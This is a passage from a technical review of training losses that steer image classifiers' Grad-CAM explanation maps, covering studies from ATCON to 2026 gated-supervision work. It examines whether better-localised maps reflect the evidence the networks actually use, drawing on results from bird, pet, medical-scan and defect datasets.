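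A loss can instead reward agreement between two explanation methods. Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues (2022), in *ATCON*, start from the observation that different methods often highlight different parts of the same picture, especially when the training set is small. They use Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which makes a finer map from the guided gradient described earlier. Because the two maps have different resolutions, the comparison takes several steps:

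1. Compute a Grad-CAM map G₁ and a Guided Backpropagation map for the top predicted class.
2. Turn the Guided Backpropagation map into a soft mask and multiply the picture by it.
3. Run the masked picture through the network and compute a new Grad-CAM map G₂.
4. Use the negative correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps as the loss:

$$L_{\text{agree}} = -\operatorname{corr}(G_1,G_2)$$

If the masking leaves the Grad-CAM map unchanged, the correlation is 1 and the loss is at its minimum. A network whose map always highlighted the centre of the picture would also reach this minimum. Mirzazadeh and colleagues therefore first train the classifier in the ordinary way, then fine-tune it on the agreement loss alone. The fine-tuning uses no labels, but they use labelled validation pictures to choose the best version of the model.

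The benefit on PASCAL VOC disappeared as the training set grew. A ResNet-50's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects detected, rose from 46.9 to 51.6 with four training pictures per class, but fell from 68.3 to 68.2 with 16 and from 77.6 to 77.3 with 135. The overlap between its maps and the annotated boxes rose by at most 1.8 points. On four-second hospital videos, with 16 training clips per event and a self-supervised pretraining step, the F1 score rose from 23.1 to 29.7, but the test set had only 35 clips per event.

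Mirzazadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to keep its maps consistent between layers, an idea taken from *Sharpen Focus*. With four pictures per class, this raised the F1 score from 46.9 to 48.8 but reduced the overlap from 50.0% to 47.8%. They didn't test the full method, because they left out the separation loss. Still, the result shows that accuracy can improve while the map gets worse.

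When a classifier has to learn new classes, an older version of the same network can supply the second map. Training only on new pictures makes the network forget the old classes (catastrophic forgetting). The usual remedy, distillation, keeps the new network's scores for the old classes close to the old network's scores. Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, argue that the scores can stay close even when the network starts relying on different parts of the picture. In one of their examples, the distillation loss for a picture of a telephone is 0.09 whether the map stays on the right region or moves away from it.

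They therefore also compare the Grad-CAM maps. Let Q^old and Q^new be the two networks' maps for the same old class on a new picture. For example, they might compare the maps for "horse" on a picture of a zebra. After dividing each map by the square root of the sum of its squared values, they add up the differences:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{Q^{\text{old}}_{ij}}{\lVert Q^{\text{old}}\rVert}-\frac{Q^{\text{new}}_{ij}}{\lVert Q^{\text{new}}\rVert}\right|$$

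The loss compares maps for the old class with the highest score on the new picture. The method needs the old network and labels for the new classes, but no pictures of the old classes. This loss would be zero for a network that learned nothing new, so the task loss has to drive the learning. The loss also preserves the old network's mistakes. If the old network recognised boats by the water, the loss encourages the new one to do the same.

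Dhar and colleagues report that adding this term to distillation improved overall accuracy on subsets of ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) treats the method as an extension of earlier work in which a teacher network's attention guides a student. *D3Former* (2022) used a similar loss in a network that combines convolutions with a transformer, but applied it only to a small set of stored pictures.

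### Filling a segmentation mask

The loss that Hundal and colleagues tested in 2026, called CAMAL, penalises activation outside a mask and rewards activation inside it:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}(1-M_{ij})}-\frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}}$$

With H between 0 and 1, the loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the map is 1 throughout the object and 0 everywhere else. An empty map scores 0, so the model can no longer minimize the loss by shrinking the map.

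Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans labelled normal, benign or malignant; pictures of 37 breeds of cat and dog; and pictures of 102 kinds of flower. For each combination of network and dataset, they used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and trains ten copies of the network, each tested on a different part. The table compares ordinary training (left of each arrow) with training on the map loss (right). Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and the cells where the map is above 0.7.

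| Network | Overlap, pets | Accuracy, pets | Accuracy, ultrasound | Accuracy, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8 → 67.2 | 73.9 → 78.2 | 80.1 → 84.1 | 90.1 → 92.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.7 → 71.2 | 72.8 → 81.5 | 71.9 → 83.8 | 92.6 → 93.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.8 → 71.3 | 83.4 → 85.6 | 83.3 → 85.6 | 94.9 → 95.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.9 → 79.9 | 86.6 → 84.0 | 70.3 → 82.3 | 88.6 → 93.8 |
| SwinV2-T | 8.9 → 73.4 | 89.4 → 90.8 | 85.3 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
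| MaxViT-T | 7.5 → 73.9 | 93.8 → 93.9 | 89.0 → 89.6 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

The overlap increased greatly for every network. It rose just as clearly on flowers, to 70–81%, and on ultrasound, to 34–44%. But a map from ordinary training can be in the right place and still have a low overlap. If the cells above 0.7 cover a tenth of a dog and nothing else, the overlap is 10%, even though every highlighted cell is on the dog. Much of the increase could therefore come from maps that grew to fill the animal, which the loss rewards.

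The loss still has a degenerate solution. Suppose one channel responds evenly across any cat or dog, and the head gives it the same large weight for all 37 breeds. Its contribution cancels in the softmax, but it dominates the map for each breed and fills the mask almost perfectly. The network could then satisfy the loss without changing how it tells the breeds apart. We don't know whether this happened, but it would be easy to check by comparing the maps for the correct breed and a wrong one. If they were nearly identical, their overlap with the mask would be little evidence of how the network chooses between breeds.

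Hundal and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. They blacked out pixels from the highest map value to the lowest and tracked the network's confidence. They then started from a black picture and restored the pixels in the same order. If the map is good, confidence falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second. Averaged over all the combinations, the area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower with the map loss than with ordinary training, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. These improvements are small compared with the sixfold or greater increase in overlap on pets. Each comparison also involves two different networks, so part of the change may come from differences in how they respond to blacked-out pixels in general.

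Accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations. The map loss added at most 2.3 points wherever ordinary training already reached 89% or more. The largest gains, of about 12 points, came from ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 on ultrasound, where ordinary training did badly. ViT-B/16's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across folds, so a few failed runs may account for much of its gain. ConvNeXt-T is newer than ResNet-18, yet it did worse under ordinary training on both ultrasound and pets. This suggests that the training settings didn't suit it, and that the map loss may partly have made up for them.

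The smaller gains are also hard to separate from chance. Hundal and colleagues trained the networks with their map loss twice, because they ran a separate comparison with regions from CLIP. SwinV2-T's average accuracy on ultrasound was 87.8% in one set of runs and 85.5% in the other. That 2.3-point difference is almost as large as the network's gain over ordinary training.

The game-playing agents gave a similar result. Hundal and colleagues trained five agents with the map loss and five without it in each of four ViZDoom environments, whose tasks range from shooting a single monster to dodging fireballs. The map loss significantly increased the overlap between the agents' maps and the relevant objects. It also raised the agents' average reward, but not by a statistically significant amount.

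The comparison with CLIP's regions raises the most doubt about why accuracy improved. Networks trained on those regions had maps that overlapped the true masks by only 2% to 13%, often less than after ordinary training. Training on the segmentation masks raised the overlap to between 34% and 81%, but those networks were more accurate in only half of the 18 combinations. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of these losses may be better maps rather than better predictions. The gains in accuracy seem to depend little on whether the map covers the right object, so they may come from a general effect of adding a second loss, such as less overfitting.

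## Does a better-placed map mean the model uses better evidence?

A map loss can move the map onto the right object while the network's predictions still depend on the background, and a recent experiment found networks where this happened. To find out whether the network's evidence has also changed, we have to measure how its output responds to changes in the picture.

### Localisation, faithfulness and consistency

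In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) separate three properties of a map that papers on map losses often treat as one. Localisation is how well the map overlaps a region people have marked. Faithfulness is how well it identifies the parts of the picture that change the output when we alter them. Consistency under transformation means that the map changes with the picture, so mirroring the picture also mirrors the map.

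Suppose a network recognises boats by the water. A map that highlights the water is faithful but has poor localisation. It is also consistent if it moves when the water moves. If training then shifts the map onto the boat while the network still relies on the water, localisation improves but faithfulness gets worse. If a paper reports only localisation, this would look like a success.

The simplest measure of localisation is the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the marked region. The score is the percentage of pictures where it does. A second measure, which we'll call the inside share, is the fraction of the map's total value that falls inside the region. It is also called "relevance mass accuracy", "content heatmap" and "energy in box". Neither measure requires the map to fill the region, but intersection over union does.

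For faithfulness, the usual tests are deletion and insertion, which Hundal and colleagues also used. If p_c(q) is the probability of the class once deletion has removed a fraction q of the pixels, starting with the highest map values, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\int_0^1 p_c(q)\,dq$$

A low score is good for deletion and a high score is good for insertion, where q is the fraction of pixels restored. A third test, iterative removal of features, removes patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels and gives a higher score when the probability falls faster.

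We can try deletion on the two-channel example by treating each cell as a pixel and setting both of its activations to zero. The cat map ranks the top-left cell first, and removing it lowers the probability of "cat" from 32% to 10%. The top-right cell ranks second, but removing it as well raises the probability to 12%, because that cell adds more to the dog logit than to the cat logit. When all the cells are blank, both logits are zero and the probability is 50%, above the original 32%.

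That last value depends only on how the network responds to a blank picture, yet it counts towards the score. Real photographs with patches removed have the same problem, since few networks have trained on such images. Akter and colleagues warn that the result can change with the replacement colour, the shape of the patches and the order of removal.

### Why an optimised map is a weaker check

As the first section explained, training a network on its map makes the map a weaker check on what evidence the network uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after ordinary training 80% of networks that rely on a tumour have well-placed maps, compared with 20% of networks that rely on something else. Seeing a well-placed map then multiplies by 4 the odds that a network relies on the tumour.

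Now suppose we train on the map, and the figures become 95% and 90%. Seeing a well-placed map then multiplies the odds that the network relies on the tumour by only 1.06. The training may well have taught some networks to rely on the tumour, but we can't tell how many from their maps. People can even train networks to produce misleading maps while keeping their accuracy.

Testing on new pictures doesn't solve this problem. If the maps are well placed there too, the network has learned to produce such maps in general, but it may still not rely on the marked region. Switching to a closely related map may not help either. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical for a network with a pooled linear head, so agreement between them adds no information.

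### Rewarding maps that follow the picture

Contrastive Grad-CAM consistency trains on the map without any marked regions. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) randomly scales, crops and flips each training picture and computes the map of the result. It then applies the same changes to the original picture's map. Training pushes these two maps to match each other and to differ from the maps of other pictures in the batch.

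Write T_i for the alteration applied to picture x_i, and g for the Grad-CAM map of the class that the network predicts for the unaltered picture. The loss for that picture is

$$L_i=-\ln\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The sum runs over the whole batch, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. By our calculation, a batch of 32 gives a loss of 3.47 if all the maps are equally similar, and about 1.65 if the matching maps are identical and no others overlap. On ImageNet validation images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a loss of 3.15 and one trained on this loss had 2.64.

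A map spread evenly over every picture would also be consistent, but including the other pictures in the batch prevents this. When Pillai and colleagues left them out and only penalised differences between the matching maps, the inside share was 39.8%, compared with 54.8% after ordinary training and 71.8% with the full loss. Accuracy was 76.1% with ordinary training and 74.6% with the full loss, which took about 100 hours to train instead of 70.

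Pillai and colleagues assume that Grad-CAM is truthful, but two of their own results give reasons for caution. They measured the same networks with contrastive top-down attention, an explanation method that the loss did not use. The inside share rose by only 0.7 points, from 74.8% to 75.5%, compared with 17 points under Grad-CAM. Although they present this as a sign that the improvement generalises, most of the change seems to be specific to the map they optimised, because the inside share under the second method could have risen by 25 points.

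The other result comes from UnRel, a set of pictures with objects in unusual settings, such as a person riding a giraffe. The inside share rose from 51.7% to 74.2%, while accuracy fell from 40.7% to 38.3%. A network that had become less dependent on context should gain accuracy on such pictures, or at least lose less than on ordinary ones, but it lost slightly more than on ImageNet.

Some of the evidence is positive. The insertion score on ImageNet rose from 0.486 to 0.522, and accuracy improved on all four datasets with many similar classes, by 2.1 points on aircraft and 1.4 on birds. Pillai and colleagues attribute this to the loss acting as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. The loss could limit overfitting even if the maps remained a poor guide to what the network uses.

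### The same loss on brain scans

Akter and colleagues tested this loss on 3,064 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) slices from 233 patients, each showing one of three types of brain tumour. They divided the patients into five groups and trained five pairs of ResNet-50 networks, testing each pair on a different group. All of a patient's slices stayed in one group, so no network was tested on a patient it had trained on. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the loss didn't use the outlines.

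| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Inside share | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Higher |

Localisation improved for all three tumour types, but faithfulness improved on one test, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third. The changes in faithfulness may be noise, because the insertion and deletion scores had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 across the five groups. Akter and colleagues also used only one random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they trained the same networks again.

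In our reading, the scores for separate tumour types suggest that deletion and insertion were partly measuring something other than the map. After ordinary training, meningiomas scored 0.96 on insertion and 0.69 on deletion, while pituitary tumours scored 0.43 and 0.07. Meningiomas therefore had a high probability in both tests, and pituitary tumours had a low one in both. We would expect this if the network tended to classify any heavily altered scan as a meningioma, whatever the map showed.

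The consistency loss may have changed that tendency. Meningioma scores fell on both tests, to 0.90 and 0.41, while the insertion score for gliomas rose from 0.81 to 0.92. The overall deletion score rose despite the fall for meningiomas, so it must have risen for at least one other type. The groups of patients differ too much for us to be sure. Reporting what each network predicts for a fully altered scan would show how much of the result comes from a change in that tendency.

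The dataset also has a known bias. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. They propose that the radiologists' choice of slices revealed the tumour type. In the study by Akter and colleagues, both kinds of network identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's brightest pixel was on the tumour in only 7% of those slices after ordinary training and 13% with the consistency loss. If a network uses the rest of the slice, a faithful map should fall outside the tumour, and moving it onto the tumour would make it less faithful.

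The random crops may also have weakened the test. Some kept only 8% of the slice's area, so they could miss the tumour entirely. A map confined to the tumour would be blank in such a crop and could not match anything, so the loss would favour networks with some activation elsewhere. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that the crops may exclude relevant anatomy. They didn't measure consistency, which the loss targets, and showed only selected examples of it.

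The evidence of faithfulness is stronger for CAMAL, the mask-filling loss. Hundal and colleagues report a deletion score 39% lower and an insertion score 35% higher than with recent work, but the comparison is with networks they trained on regions from CLIP. Those networks' maps often overlapped the objects less than maps from ordinary training did. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL's deletion score was 13.6% lower and its insertion score 6.4% higher. Both changes are at least in the right direction, unlike those on the brain scans.

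Even so, these gains don't show whether the networks changed what they rely on, because each network's own map determined the order in which pixels were removed. If two networks relied equally on the whole animal, but one's map covered all of it and the other's covered only an ear, the first would do better on deletion. We could separate a change in evidence from a change in the map by removing the same pixels from the images given to both networks, for example everything inside the mask.

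### Training a gate instead of the map

If optimising the map spoils it as a check, we might use the annotations in a different way and keep the map for evaluation. This is the approach of *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), in which Liang and colleagues add a gate to the end of the backbone. The gate gives each cell a value between 0 and 1, and the classifier multiplies the features in that cell by this value before pooling:

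$$G_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(v_0+\sum_k v_k A_{ij}^k\Big),\qquad y^c=b^c+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The weights v_k are the same for every class. During training, a loss pushes the gate towards 1 inside the annotated box and towards 0 outside it. Liang and colleagues then draw the Grad-CAM map of the predicted class from the features before the gate, so the map is not part of the loss.

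They compared this with direct supervision, which applies the same loss to a map built from the true class's head weights. This map is a CAM with a sigmoid in place of the final ReLU, so training on it needs no second backward pass on ResNet-50. The comparison used the CUB-200 bird dataset and three random seeds.

To score localisation, they drew boxes around the parts of the map above a threshold and counted how often a box overlapped the annotated one by at least 30%, 50% or 70%. They took the best threshold for each level and averaged the three results. The table also includes three control experiments:

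| Training | Localisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 0.749 |
| Gate, with the backbone frozen | 0.597 | 0.731 |
| Gate, with boxes from other pictures | 0.619 | 0.734 |
| Gate trained, but classifier ignores it | 0.683 | 0.751 |
| Gate | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| Direct map supervision | 0.769 | 0.737 |

The gate achieved about 70% of the improvement from direct supervision, with almost no change in accuracy. Direct supervision lowered accuracy by 1.2 points at this setting, but a smaller loss weight avoided most of that drop. In single runs, direct supervision with the smaller weight reached a localisation score of 0.710 and an accuracy of 0.748, while the gate reached 0.717 and 0.747.

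The form of the loss also mattered. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with one based on the inside share, the gate scored 0.658 and direct supervision 0.651. With a loss based on overlap, the gate scored 0.690 and direct supervision 0.696. Direct supervision was clearly ahead only with the original loss, so we can't attribute its lead solely to having the map in the loss.

These scores partly reflect how much of the bird the map covers. After ordinary training, the brightest pixel was inside the box in 96.6% of pictures, and 79% of the map's total was inside. The gate raised these figures to 99.5% and 84%. Most maps were already on the bird before the gate was added, so some of the improvement must come from maps that fit the box better.

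Ordinary maps were much worse on chest radiographs, and the better method there depended on the dataset. On VinDr-CXR, the localisation score was 0.142 with ordinary training, 0.209 with the gate and 0.361 with direct supervision. On a set of pneumonia radiographs, the corresponding scores were 0.200, 0.427 and 0.420.

### Where the improvement comes from

The controls show that most of the improvement comes from training the backbone to respond differently inside and outside the box, and little from the gate itself. In the fourth row of the table, the boxes still train the gate, but the features reach the classifier without passing through it. This kept 76% of the improvement. When Liang and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the gate and the head, they kept 10%.

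Using another picture's box kept 27% of the improvement, and the rest required the picture's own box. Most photographers put the bird near the middle, so even a box from another picture roughly shows where the bird is.

Leaving the Grad-CAM map out of the loss makes it more independent, but not fully, because the gate and the map are both built from weighted sums of the same feature maps. If training makes those feature maps follow the boxes, the Grad-CAM map will tend to follow the boxes too, whether or not the network bases its decision on the regions inside them.

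The gate can also affect the map directly. Raising an activation changes the logit in two ways, through the features that the gate multiplies and through the gate's own value. If G′ is the slope of the sigmoid in that cell, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(G_{ij}\,w_k^c+G'_{ij}\,v_k\sum_m w_m^c A_{ij}^m\Big)$$

The second term contains the gate's weight v_k, so it can imprint the gate's pattern on the map. To test for this, Liang and colleagues redrew the maps of the trained networks with the gate detached, which removes the second term. Detaching the gate after training doesn't change the network or its predictions, unlike detaching the channel weights during training.

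| Network | Ordinary training | Gate | Gate, map redrawn with the gate detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| Swin-T | 0.280 | 0.896 | 0.256 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.291 | 0.253 | 0.255 |

Detaching the gate made almost no difference on ResNet-50. On Swin-T, it removed the entire improvement and left the map slightly worse than after ordinary training. The undetached map had a correlation of 0.91 with the gate, so it mostly showed the gate. Judged only by the rise from 0.280 to 0.896, Swin-T would look like the method's greatest success. On ConvNeXt-T, the gate didn't help. With the gate detached, the DenseNet-121 networks for chest radiographs kept 94% of their improvement on the pneumonia set and 78% on VinDr-CXR.

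Supervising the backbone doesn't always carry over to Grad-CAM, even when the model has no gate. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, the September 2026 study that applied its loss to the plain average of the feature maps, used photographs of glass bottles, 63 of them defective. It scored maps by the probability that a random defect pixel has a higher value than a random pixel elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance.

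With synthetic defects added to the training set, EfficientNet-B0's averaged activations improved from 0.531 to 0.627, but its Grad-CAM score rose only from 0.752 to 0.772, which was not statistically significant. Without the synthetic defects, MobileNetV2's activations improved from 0.563 to 0.585 and its Grad-CAM score stayed at 0.623. The two significant Grad-CAM gains were both on ResNet-50, the weakest classifier, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the eight comparisons. Each run tested localisation on only 9 to 12 defective photographs.

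One likely reason for the difference from the bird experiment is that the gate learns its own channel weights. It can match the box by weighting some channels more than others, while a plain average weights them all equally. Liang and colleagues also had thousands of annotated pictures. Both kinds of map may be the wrong tool for finding defects. PatchCore, which was designed for that task and trained only on intact bottles, scored 0.983.

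### Testing the network without a map

The most direct way to avoid the loss of independence is to alter regions of the picture and measure accuracy instead of relying on the map. Liang and colleagues added noise or blur to 1,000 bird pictures, either inside or outside the annotated box. With the strongest damage inside the box, accuracy was 4.8% after ordinary training and 2.1% with the gate. With the same damage outside the box, accuracy was 71.1% and 72.0%, respectively.

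The network with the gate therefore depended more on the bird. There is little evidence that it depended less on the background, because that difference was smaller than the variation between random seeds. Bird classification is also a mild test, because the background isn't a reliable guide to the species and an ordinarily trained network already relies mainly on the bird.

Liang and colleagues set a harder test by combining pictures of cats and dogs with new backgrounds, so that the background predicted the species during training. They trained one network with the gate and another with direct map supervision. The inside share was 35% with the gate and 62% with direct supervision. They describe both sets of maps as strongly concentrated on the animal, although 35% seems low for that description. When they showed the networks only the animal, accuracy was 50% to 52%, no better than guessing.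 Swapping the background changed about 74% of the predictions.

The network with direct supervision had most of its map on the animal but still relied on the background to classify the image. One possible cause is the degenerate solution described for CAMAL, in which a channel that responds to any animal fills the map for every class but cancels in the softmax.

The gate's failure probably has a different cause, because the gate does restrict which cells reach the classifier. Each cell in a late layer responds to a much larger part of the picture than its own grid square. A cell on the dog's back can carry information about the surrounding grass, and the gate lets that information through. Even an exact map of the cells the classifier used would then highlight the dog when the classifier was relying on the grass.

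Liang and colleagues give no results on these pictures for ordinary training, so we can't tell whether the boxes reduced the dependence on background. Their test is still a good way to check any map loss. Li and colleagues used the same principle in their boat experiment, and the networks trained with masks did become more accurate when boat and water appeared separately. Spatial supervision can therefore change what a network relies on, but accuracy on such pictures is better evidence of that change than the map is.
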